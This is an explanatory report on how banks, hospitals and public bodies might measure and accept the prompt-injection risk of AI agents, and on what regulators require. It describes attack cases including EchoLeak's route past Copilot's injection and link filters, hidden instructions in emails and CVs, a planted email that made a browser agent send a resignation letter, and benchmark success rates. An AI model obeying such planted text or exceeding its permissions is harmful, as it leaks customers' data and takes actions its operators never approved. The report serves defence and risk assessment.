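# Measuring the prompt-injection risk of AI agents in regulated sectors, and why no standard way exists

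## What prompt injection is and what it means to accept its risk

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The term dates from 2022, and OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, lists prompt injection as the top risk for such applications. A successful attack on a chatbot may produce only an odd answer. The attack matters more against an AI agent because an agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, make payments, edit files and look things up.

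Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies have to assess a risk before they accept it. They can buy defences against prompt injection, but they have no agreed way to measure how secure their own agent is once those defences are running.

### How an agent reads and acts

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle customer correspondence. The agent reads 200,000 customer emails and attachments a year. It looks up accounts, drafts replies and can start payments of up to $5,000 without anyone's approval. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations and is responsible for it. The company that built the model or the agent product is the developer.

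A customer emails the bank to say it has charged her the same fee twice. Software combines the bank's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and her email into one text. The model continues that text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It may write a tool call, which is a short passage in an agreed format that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, such as an account number. Ordinary software outside the model detects the call, looks up the account and adds the account record to the end of the text. The model then continues from there, and may call the payment tool to refund the fee, receive a confirmation in the same way, and draft a reply to the customer.

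Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of how developers build agents, write this cycle as equations. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *O*, updates its memory *M*, forms a plan *Z* and picks an action *A*:

$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t)$$

$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

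Here *E* is the feedback from the previous action (the account record, the payment confirmation), μ is whatever procedure merges the new material into memory, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The sign ~ means the model samples its plan and its action from a probability distribution, so the same email can lead to different actions on different runs.

The bank's instructions and the customer's email both end up in *M*, and every later action depends on *M*. None of the three lines has a term for who wrote which part. Real systems add labels to mark where outside text begins and ends, but the labels are also text that the model has to interpret.

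### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from commands

According to Microsoft (2025), the weak point is that the software combines outside text with the user's instruction before passing both to the model, so if an attacker controls the outside text, the model may mistake part of it for an instruction. A plain text file is enough to carry the attack. Models usually follow the right party because developers train them to, but this is a tendency learned from examples, and no mechanism enforces it.

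In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which disputes a comparison he kept hearing from other security professionals. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A careless website builds such a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. This attack, called SQL injection, looks a lot like prompt injection because in both, something that came in as data ends up working as a command.

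But SQL injection can be completely fixed. With a parameterised query, the program gives the database a command with empty slots and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database engine treats whatever fills a slot as data, so the text can't become part of the command, whatever it says. This works because database engines already handle commands and data differently. A language model does not, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Developers can train the model to prioritise instructions or mark outside text as data, but these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

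David C instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges can manipulate into misusing them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to estimate the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the bank, this means assuming that a stranger can use the account lookup and payment tools.

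The argument rests on how current models work and is not a proof, and David C hedges it himself ("very possible", "a good chance"). Two large developers hold much the same view. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern language models. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to claim the opposite, which gives the concession some weight, although a company that calls a problem unsolvable also lowers the standard that customers will hold it to.

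The claim applies only to the model. The software around it can still rule out particular harms. If the bank's agent had no access to a payment tool, for example, no email could make it pay anybody.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in material that the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page, a shared file or the output of a tool. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, knowing that the recruiter's software uses a model to score it. The instruction can be invisible to a person, for instance if it is white text on a white page. Microsoft adds that attacks can also arrive in images, audio and video as models become able to process them.

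The bank has to worry mainly about indirect prompt injection. The agent works for the bank, and the emails are content it processes, so even a genuine customer who plants instructions in an email is attacking indirectly. The attacker only needs an email address that the agent reads, not a password or a malicious program.

Microsoft sorts the possible harm into data that leaves the organisation and actions that the user never intended, and notes that many injections cause neither. OpenAI gives an example of an unintended action, which it found by running an automated attacker against its own browser agent. The attacker put a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write a routine out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI used this internal demonstration to harden the product.

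### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented case in a commercial product. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using data their employer keeps in Microsoft 365. Security researchers found that an outsider could get Copilot to send them internal data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. The researchers told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

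Aim Labs, which found the flaw, reports in *EchoLeak* that an attacker could have obtained anything in the model's context, including the whole chat history, the files Copilot had fetched to answer a question, and details such as user and organisation names. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Aim Labs thinks it very likely that an organisation with Copilot's default settings was at risk until the fix, but it sells a product against this type of attack, so that estimate deserves a little caution.

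Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes the attack to a combination he had already seen in a dozen products: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, trace how it got past Microsoft's injection filter and a second safeguard that removes suspicious links, then sent the data out through images that load automatically and a Microsoft service that the application's security rules trusted. The bank's agent is designed to access private data and read text from strangers, and replying to the sender would give it a way to send that data out.

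### The defences on sale

Developers train the model to resist injections, as OpenAI does when it retrains its browser agent on attacks found by its automated attacker. Filters scan incoming text and block suspected injections. Permission limits restrict the agent to the tools and data its task requires. Isolation keeps outside text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. Human approval requires a person to confirm a risky action before the agent takes it.

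Microsoft divides such measures into probabilistic and deterministic defences, a distinction that matters to anyone quantifying the risk. A probabilistic defence, such as training or a filter, makes an attack less likely to succeed but will sometimes miss one. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails. It is usually a deterministic control, a limit that ordinary software outside the model enforces whatever text the model reads. The bank's $5,000 ceiling is a deterministic control if the payment system refuses larger sums. If the ceiling exists only in the agent's instructions, the model reads it as text alongside the attack, which may override it. Human approval fits neither type well, since it depends on how closely a person still checks requests after reviewing dozens of them.

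Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for organisations that build on its products, warns that filters sometimes block legitimate work and tells designers to expect some attacks to succeed whatever defences they install. David C advises buyers against any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection. Sellers' figures for how often a given defence fails need separate scrutiny.

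### Residual risk and its acceptance

Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place. Risk acceptance is a named person's recorded decision to operate with a stated residual risk. Stating the risk is most of the difficulty, because the person who signs must write down roughly how large it is. David C tells risk owners that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, that no product or appliance removes it, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. An organisation that runs an agent on text from strangers therefore takes on a residual risk, whether or not anyone has recorded a decision to accept it.

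The same bank faces a more familiar decision when a routine scan finds a known flaw in a component of its customer website and the supplier needs three months to fix it. A senior officer must decide whether the site stays up. She can look up the flaw's severity score in a public database. She can also read a report from penetration testers, specialists the bank pays to try to break in, who tried to exploit the flaw on this site, and consult records of what earlier break-ins cost the bank and others like it.

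Any of these can mislead her. EchoLeak has two severity scores. GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, lists a 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and a 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scorers filled in the same eight-entry form, so a reader can see that they agreed on six entries and disagreed on two: whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component, and whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it. An officer who thinks one of the scores is wrong knows what to ask about. A shared method doesn't guarantee the right answer, but it makes disagreements traceable, and assessments of agents mostly lack this.

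The same officer has much less information about the email agent's risk. A severity score describes one flaw in one product. Microsoft's repair closed EchoLeak but did not make the model any harder to confuse, and no database records how easily a stranger could get this bank's agent to make a payment. She can hire testers, but the profession has no agreed rule for how many attempts they should make or what counts as a success, so a clean report from one team may mean less than a bad report from another. There are also few loss records. The official count of customers affected by EchoLeak is zero, which doesn't help anyone estimate what an incident costs.

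The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that existing evaluation methods can give different results after small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly capture real deployments. The agencies conclude that this can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST asked industry and researchers to suggest methods for measuring agent security in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*.

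Until methods mature, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The bank's agent handles account data and starts payments, so an officer who signs off on it goes beyond that advice. The one firm figure she has from the bank's description of the agent is the $5,000 limit on a single payment. She cannot tell from the description how many payments one email could set off, how many of the 200,000 messages will be attacks, or how many of those attacks will work.

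## What regulators require firms to show

An officer who must state how large a risk is can check her regulator's rules and guidance for four things: whether the firm must assess the risk, what method it must use, what unit it must report the result in, and what result is too high.

Bank regulators have answered all four before, for a different risk. In 1996 they adopted capital rules that required a bank with a large trading business to estimate, each day, a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The bank could build its own model, but it had to give the estimate in dollars and count how often its actual loss had exceeded the estimate in the past 250 trading days. A good model should produce two or three such days. With five or more, the bank had to hold more capital, and with ten, the multiplier that set its capital rose by a third.

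Nothing that regulators have issued for AI agents is as complete.

### US banks and the model-risk guidance

From 2011 until April 2026, US banks checked their statistical models, such as those that predict loan defaults, under guidance from their federal supervisors. Banks and their suppliers relied heavily on it, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). On 17 April three agencies replaced it: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because such models "are novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), repeats the exclusion and includes a plan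 to ask banks how they use such systems.

The revised guidance would fit an agent badly in any case. It defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and validating a model includes comparing its output with what later happened. If a model forecasts that 3% of borrowers will default, the bank can wait and count the defaults. An agent that answers email and starts payments doesn't forecast how often attackers will hijack it, so the bank has no estimate to check against what happens. Even for the models inside its scope, the guidance leaves performance thresholds to each bank. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices.

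The bank has to assess its agent despite the exclusion. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, takes this to mean that agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. But the officer assessing the email agent has no equivalent of the guidance her colleagues use for the credit model.

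If the bank bought the agent, the same three agencies' 2023 guidance on managing suppliers also applies. Banks should examine a supplier before signing, write the necessary rights into the contract, and keep monitoring afterwards, with more effort where more is at stake. The bank stays responsible for work it hands to others. The guidance doesn't specify a security test that a supplier's product should pass, so the bank must decide what evidence to request.

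### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November 2026 the OCC addressed agents directly in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a document for its own examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence.

The framework lists prompt injection among the threats to banks' AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework also sorts AI uses into four illustrative tiers by possible consequences and autonomy. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers uses with significant autonomy and a possible customer or financial impact. PYMNTS's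 *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) gives autonomous payment bots as a top-tier example. The bank's email agent also starts payments without approval, so it would very probably fall in Tier 1.

The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to a tier. Higher-risk uses "may warrant" tighter limits on autonomy, closer human oversight and more rigorous testing. The examples of evidence that controls work include red teaming, in which people or programs simulate attacks. The OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when its output varies from run to run or a supplier changes the model, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes.

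These questions are useful to examiners, but they are not standards for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with the framework and sets no new expectations in it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the wording is permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. If an examiner asks whether a bank has red-teamed its agent, the bank can truthfully say yes whether it made ten attempts or ten thousand.

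The tiers rank how bad a failure would be, so they could also mislead a reader who takes them for a measurement of security. Two banks' payment agents could both be in Tier 1 even if almost every attack succeeded against one and almost none succeeded against the other.

### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

By then, 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agentic AI, according to a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, 2026). A Reuters report carried by TechCentral (2026) splits that figure into 29% running pilots and 23% that had gone further. The survey covered 352 financial firms, and the other respondents were 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Most of the industry's AI projects were in back-office work such as software engineering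 and data management, so an agent like the bank's, which reads strangers' emails and can pay them, was probably still unusual.

By June, US supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to another Reuters report, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, carried by CNA. They asked banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to show their controls, including "kill switches". Reuters' sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. Two months earlier, however, the agencies had excluded AI agents from their model-risk guidance.

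By October, regulators were asking about agents in particular. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking what limits banks place on agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, and whether the bank can trace and audit their decisions. They also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people stay involved in key decisions, and how the bank would shut the system down.

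European supervisors were more concerned with recovery. British authorities were encouraging the largest banks to consider backup systems entirely separate from their main technology. The European Central Bank had given lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats. Supervisors were also asking euro-zone banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Much of this concerns attackers who use AI against banks rather than attackers who take over a bank's own agent, though a tested off switch helps with both.

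The list of questions may be incomplete, because it comes from unnamed sources and the US agencies and the Bank of England declined to comment. Regulators reportedly asked whether controls exist, and a bank can answer most of the questions with a diagram and a policy document. None of the reported questions is about how often an attack on an agent succeeds. The sources said US regulators were still gathering information and were "not yet being prescriptive".

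### Treasury, FINRA, the FSB and DORA

In February 2026 the US Treasury released a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's general AI framework to financial firms. Market Realist's *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, an article built largely around a security vendor, describes the framework as flexible enough for firms of any size and as a common vocabulary for technical, legal and business staff. A group that Treasury formed with the industry also produced a glossary, the AI Lexicon, so that managers "don't speak past each other", as quoted in Independent Banker. Examiners also use the Lexicon, and the OCC's framework has its own glossary, which includes prompt injection. Regulators and banks are therefore close to agreeing on what prompt injection means, but they are still some way from agreeing on how to measure it.

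FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, covered AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. Its concerns include agents that act without human approval, exceed their intended authority, or take steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms monitor what agents can access, record what they do and limit their behaviour. The report creates no new legal duty, but FINRA's existing supervision rules apply whether a person or a program does the work.

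The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed non-binding "sound practices" in June 2026 and took comments until 2 July. TechCentral reports that the FSB wants firms to set boundaries on what agents can do and to require human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above certain thresholds. A payment threshold, such as the bank's $5,000 ceiling, limits the damage from one successful attack but does not measure how many attacks will succeed.

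The European Union comes closest to prescribing a test. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage their technology risks and test their systems. Larger or more critical firms that supervisors select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Specialists study who is likely to attack the firm and how, then imitate those attacks on its live systems while only a few insiders know about the test. The firm then reports the findings and its plan for fixing the problems.

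After the test, the authority attests that the firm carried it out as the rules require. DORA has no pass mark, and the attestation does not measure how secure the firm is. The test would include the email agent only if the agent supported one of the critical functions under test and the testers chose to attack it. A three-year cycle is also slow for a system whose supplier may change the model several times a year.

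### Hospitals and public bodies

For two decades, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, has required US hospitals to make an "accurate and thorough assessment" of risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data. The rule also applies to health insurers and to suppliers that handle such data for hospitals or insurers. The assessment clearly has to cover an agent that reads referral letters and updates patient records, because an injected instruction could cause it to send a record to a stranger (confidentiality) or change an entry (integrity).

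The rule does not prescribe a method. Guidance from the US health department lets a hospital rate likelihood and impact in words, such as high, medium and low, or in figures. The hospital must then reduce the risk to a "reasonable and appropriate level", given its size, its technical capabilities and the cost. If two hospitals installed the same agent with the same permissions, one could enter "low" in its risk register and the other "high", and an inspector would have no reference measurement to show which was right.

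US federal agencies follow a more formal procedure, set out in NIST's SP 800-37, to authorise the operation of an information system. Staff first categorise the system by the harm a failure would do. They choose security controls from a standard catalogue and put them in place, and assessors check each one. A senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs the decision. The agency continues to monitor the system while it runs.

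SP 800-37 has the most developed procedure in this section for deciding who accepts a risk and based on which documents. Assessors record whether each control satisfies its requirements. That works well for a control such as encryption, which is either in place or not. It is harder for a filter that catches most injections, because an assessor can confirm that the filter exists and runs as specified without learning what share of attacks it misses. SP 800-37 sets no acceptable share, and the official who accepts the risk relies on the agency's own risk tolerance.

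A White House budget office memo, M-25-21, adds specific risk practices for "high-impact" uses of AI, meaning those that affect people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *AI risks can't be avoided, must be managed, NIST official says* reports that Martin Stanley, a NIST researcher, praised this approach at a panel. He described risk management as weighing likelihoods and impacts against benefits. There is no agreed way to estimate the likelihood for prompt injection.

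### The EU AI Act

Of these texts, Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to legally requiring security against prompt injection. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to keep it throughout their life. These systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use or output by exploiting weaknesses, and the article mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. This description fits prompt injection, although the article does not use the term.

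The duty rests mainly on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider's instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the system reached in testing. The Act requires them to include metrics for accuracy but not for cybersecurity, so a provider has to declare a cybersecurity level without any agreed scale. The drafters evidently knew that measurement was unfinished, since Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

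Two limits make it less useful to the officer. First, the Act classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose. The list includes credit scoring of individuals, pricing for life and health insurance, and decisions on public benefits. An agent that answers letters about fees is generally not high-risk, even if it can make payments. Second, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

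### When an injection is also a compliance breach

These duties all concern what a firm does before anything goes wrong, while *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) examines what it owes afterwards. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu built agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product, and used lending law to show why a bank may be in breach even when an attack steals nothing.

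A US lender that refuses an applicant must send her an adverse-action notice with the main reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". If text planted in a document leads a lender's AI agent to treat an applicant's income as unverified, and the lender refuses her, the notice will give unverified income as the reason even though the planted text decided the case. Repairing the agent does not correct this legally required notice. The lender has to find out which decisions the attack affected, so it needs records that connect each decision to the material the agent read.

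Guda and colleagues report no such attack on their own system, so the example is legal reasoning about a possible event. Their model never saw raw documents, because an earlier stage extracted only the fields it needed. They warn that a crafted value inside a field could still get through. Internal audit, not adversarial testing, found their most consequential failures: an outdated policy that caused needless checks on customers, and logs that nobody could match to cases.

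This scenario also requires an attacker who wants a loan application denied, which is unusual. Most people who tamper with an application want the loan, and an approval produces no adverse-action notice. A wrongful approval could still breach the bank's duties to check identity, and a clumsy attack could unintentionally harm an applicant.

Regulation B also excuses an inaccurate notice that results from an inadvertent error, if the lender can show that it maintained procedures "reasonably adapted to avoid" such errors and corrects the mistake once it finds it. Whether an error caused by a planted instruction counts as inadvertent is open to argument. A lender relying on this provision would have to show that its precautions against injection were reasonable, and it could not point to a recognised test that the agent had passed.

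HIPAA similarly presumes a reportable breach if a hospital's agent sends a patient's record to a stranger, unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. In both settings, the firm has to prove something about an attack after it happens, and can do so only with records it had already decided to keep.

### Leaving the method to the firm

Regulators have reasons for holding back. The three US bank agencies argue that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. This is plainly true of agents, since a red-team exercise that suits the email agent would be wasted on a tool that summarises internal memos. Guidance also tends to become a requirement in practice. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that its old model-risk guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. Stanley warned federal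 agencies against "a whole ton of paperwork" and six-month approvals. The FDIC is reconsidering how it examines banks' technology and wants examiners to distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

Another reason not to set a maximum attack success rate today is that existing evaluations are unstable, as the six cyber agencies warned. Two competent laboratories might not reproduce each other's measurements, and banks would tune their agents to whatever test the regulator named.

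Firms still want more direction. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, told the White House in CBA (2025) that banks and their examiners need "a clear and consistent understanding" of what regulators expect, including for AI that banks buy from others. In the Cambridge survey, more regulators (79%) than financial firms (69%) ranked clearer guidance as a top priority. American Banker complained that the April guidance left bankers to sort out many of their concerns about agents by themselves. Law firms have told banks to study the OCC's examiner framework as a preview of future examinations, even though the OCC does not expect banks to use it. Banks may therefore treat the framework as a checklist, although it is not precise enough to be a useful one.

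The case for flexibility is strong for thresholds and controls but much weaker for units of measurement. The trading-risk rules let each bank build its own model, but the results were still comparable because every bank reported in dollars and counted its misses over the same 250 days. Even though agents vary, regulators could ask every firm to state how many attacks it tried, against what, and how many worked, while letting each firm decide what it can tolerate. That would not settle how to run the test, which is the harder problem, but an examiner could at least see when two banks meant different things by "tested".

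The table sets out what each text asks of a firm that runs an agent exposed to prompt injection.

| Text | Must the firm assess the risk? | Method | Unit | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Agents are out of scope; general risk-management duties still apply | Left to the bank | None | None |
| US third-party guidance, 2023 | Yes, for bought-in products, in proportion to the risk | Checks on the supplier and monitoring; no set security test | None | None |
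| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | No new duty, but examiners may ask | Red teaming is one example | Four tiers, which rank consequences | None |
| Treasury framework, February 2026 | Voluntary | Adapts NIST's general AI framework | No common unit for injection | Left to the firm |
| FINRA oversight report, 2026 | No new duty; existing supervision rules apply | Suggests monitoring, records and limits | None | None |
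| FSB proposal, June 2026 | Not binding | Boundaries and human approval | None for security | Payment limits that trigger approval |
| EU DORA | Yes | Regular testing; attacks on live systems at least every three years for selected firms | None | No pass mark |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Yes | Left to the organisation | Words or figures, as it chooses | "Reasonable and appropriate" |
| NIST SP 800-37 | Yes, for federal systems | Assessors check each chosen control | Whether each control meets its requirements | A senior official's judgement |
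| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Not yet settled | None fixed for cybersecurity | "Appropriate" |

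## Defining the deployment, the attacker and the harm

Regulators leave the method to the firm, so before anyone tests the email agent, the bank has to decide which system is under test, what the attacker can do, which outcomes count as harm and how to express the result. These choices can change the reported figure by a factor of ten or more, even if the agent stays the same.

### The system and who controls each part

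The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, divides an agent into the model, the safeguards around it, the harness (software that manages planning, memory and tool use) and the tools. The agent's permissions determine how much damage an injection can do, so the bank would learn little about its exposure from testing the model alone. It should test everything between an incoming email and a completed payment, including the software that extracts text from attachments and any person who checks the agent's work.

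Several companies control these parts. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition, divides responsibility for an injection that exposes personal data through a customer chatbot. The model's developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses, and the cloud platform is responsible for isolating its customers from one another. The application's developer is responsible for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot from reaching the data, and the deployer for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and preparing for incidents.

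The division of responsibility also depends on what the bank bought. If the bank runs the agent itself on rented servers, CoSAI makes it accountable for the agent's standing instructions and tool-calling prompts. If it buys a finished online service, the application's developer is accountable for both. CoSAI always assigns user input to the customer, but in a finished service it assigns retrieved documents to the developer. A stranger's email could count as either, so the bank and its supplier should agree in their contract who is accountable for it.

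CoSAI's minimum evidence list includes red-team results from the model's developer and a summary of penetration tests from the cloud provider. From the company that supplies the agent layer, it requires only documentation of the agent's behaviour and override mechanisms, plus a general security attestation. A bank that buys the parts separately could collect everything on the list and still have no results from attacks on the assembled agent. CoSAI does recommend quarterly red teaming for fully autonomous agents, which the deployer is responsible for.

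The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. The bank is the Agent Owner of the email agent.

### Every path by which outside text arrives

An attacker needs only one channel to get text in front of the model, so the bank has to list every channel and who can write to it. Strangers can write the subject line, body and attachments of an email. A customer may be able to write the reference on a payment, which the agent reads later when it looks up the account. A supplier may write the tool descriptions that the model reads.

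Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, measured how much an attack's success depends on the path it takes to the model. They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and gave 13 models the same malicious text through two paths, a tool's output and its description. They kept the task, the attacker's goal and the success rule the same. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1 the pattern was reversed, at 54.9% through the output and 6.8% through the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer on one path was weaker on the other, so a buyer who tested only one path could easily pick the wrong model for the other.

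Most models varied much less than these two. Testing only tool output understated a model's worse result by a median of 1.4 percentage points. But a bank can't know whether it has bought one of the exceptions unless somebody tests both tool output and tool descriptions. A stranger can't edit a tool description by sending an email, so the bank should treat tool descriptions as a separate risk that comes from its tool suppliers.

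Two further cases are easy to miss. An injection stored in an agent's memory can outlast the session in which it arrived, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a comparison of existing benchmarks, describes one in which the attacker spreads an attack over several pieces of content that work only when the agent reads them together. Testing each path separately would miss such an attack.

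### Every tool and permission

The bank needs to record what each tool can read, what it can change, whom it can reach and which limits ordinary software enforces on it. The bank also has to consider tools in combination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that tools that are harmless alone can leak data together. For example, the bank's account lookup could retrieve data that a reply then discloses.

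*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an organisation complete a table of tool permissions and review a written threat model (a description of who might attack and how) before it builds anything. Nobody has yet validated this framework in practice, but applying it to the email agent shows that the bank's description omits facts that determine which harms are possible: how many payments one email can start, whether the agent can pay an account the customer has never used, and whether a drafted reply is sent without anyone reading it.

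### Ranking the harms with MATRA

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, adapted NIST's general guide to risk assessment for agents. Their method has four steps.

1. The assessor draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and lists the assets worth protecting, such as databases and passwords.
2. The system's owner rates the business damage if a plausible attacker, or an accident, compromised each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The ratings are low, moderate and high.
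3. The assessor draws an attack tree for each serious harm. The harm is at the top, with the objectives that must all succeed below it, then the techniques that could achieve each objective, and finally the specific routes through this system.
4. The assessor rates the likelihood of each route by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill required and then allowing for existing controls.

An attacker will choose the easiest route to each objective but must achieve every objective. The likelihood of the harm is therefore the highest rating within each objective, then the lowest of those across objectives:

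$$L = \min_{\text{objectives}} \; \max_{\text{routes}} \; L_{\text{route}}$$

The risk score is this likelihood multiplied by the damage rating. Low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, so the score ranges from 1 (Very Low) to 9 (Very High).

Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, used by a fictional developer who runs a booking website. In one scenario, which resembles the bank's problem, a customer hides instructions in a support email and the agent sends him other customers' records. This scenario scores Very High (9). Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still send data by email or through an image link that the developer's chat program loads automatically. The score falls to Moderate (3) only when the developer both limits email to a list of permitted recipients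 and filters outgoing links. Even then, the likelihood of injection remains high because the agent still has to read customers' emails.

A read-only database role lowers the score in another scenario, which involves an accident rather than an attack. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that omits the word "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings too. This harm requires the model to write a wrong command (moderate likelihood) and the command to change the data (high likelihood). The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, moderate, which combines with high damage to give a score of High (6). A read-only role stops the agent from changing any data, so the second likelihood drops to low and the score to Moderate (3).

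These scores depend on MATRA's rule of giving each scenario the highest damage rating from any source. The owner rated accidental damage to the database as only moderate, but deliberate damage was rated high, so MATRA used the high rating. With the moderate rating, the same control would have lowered the score from 4 to 2.

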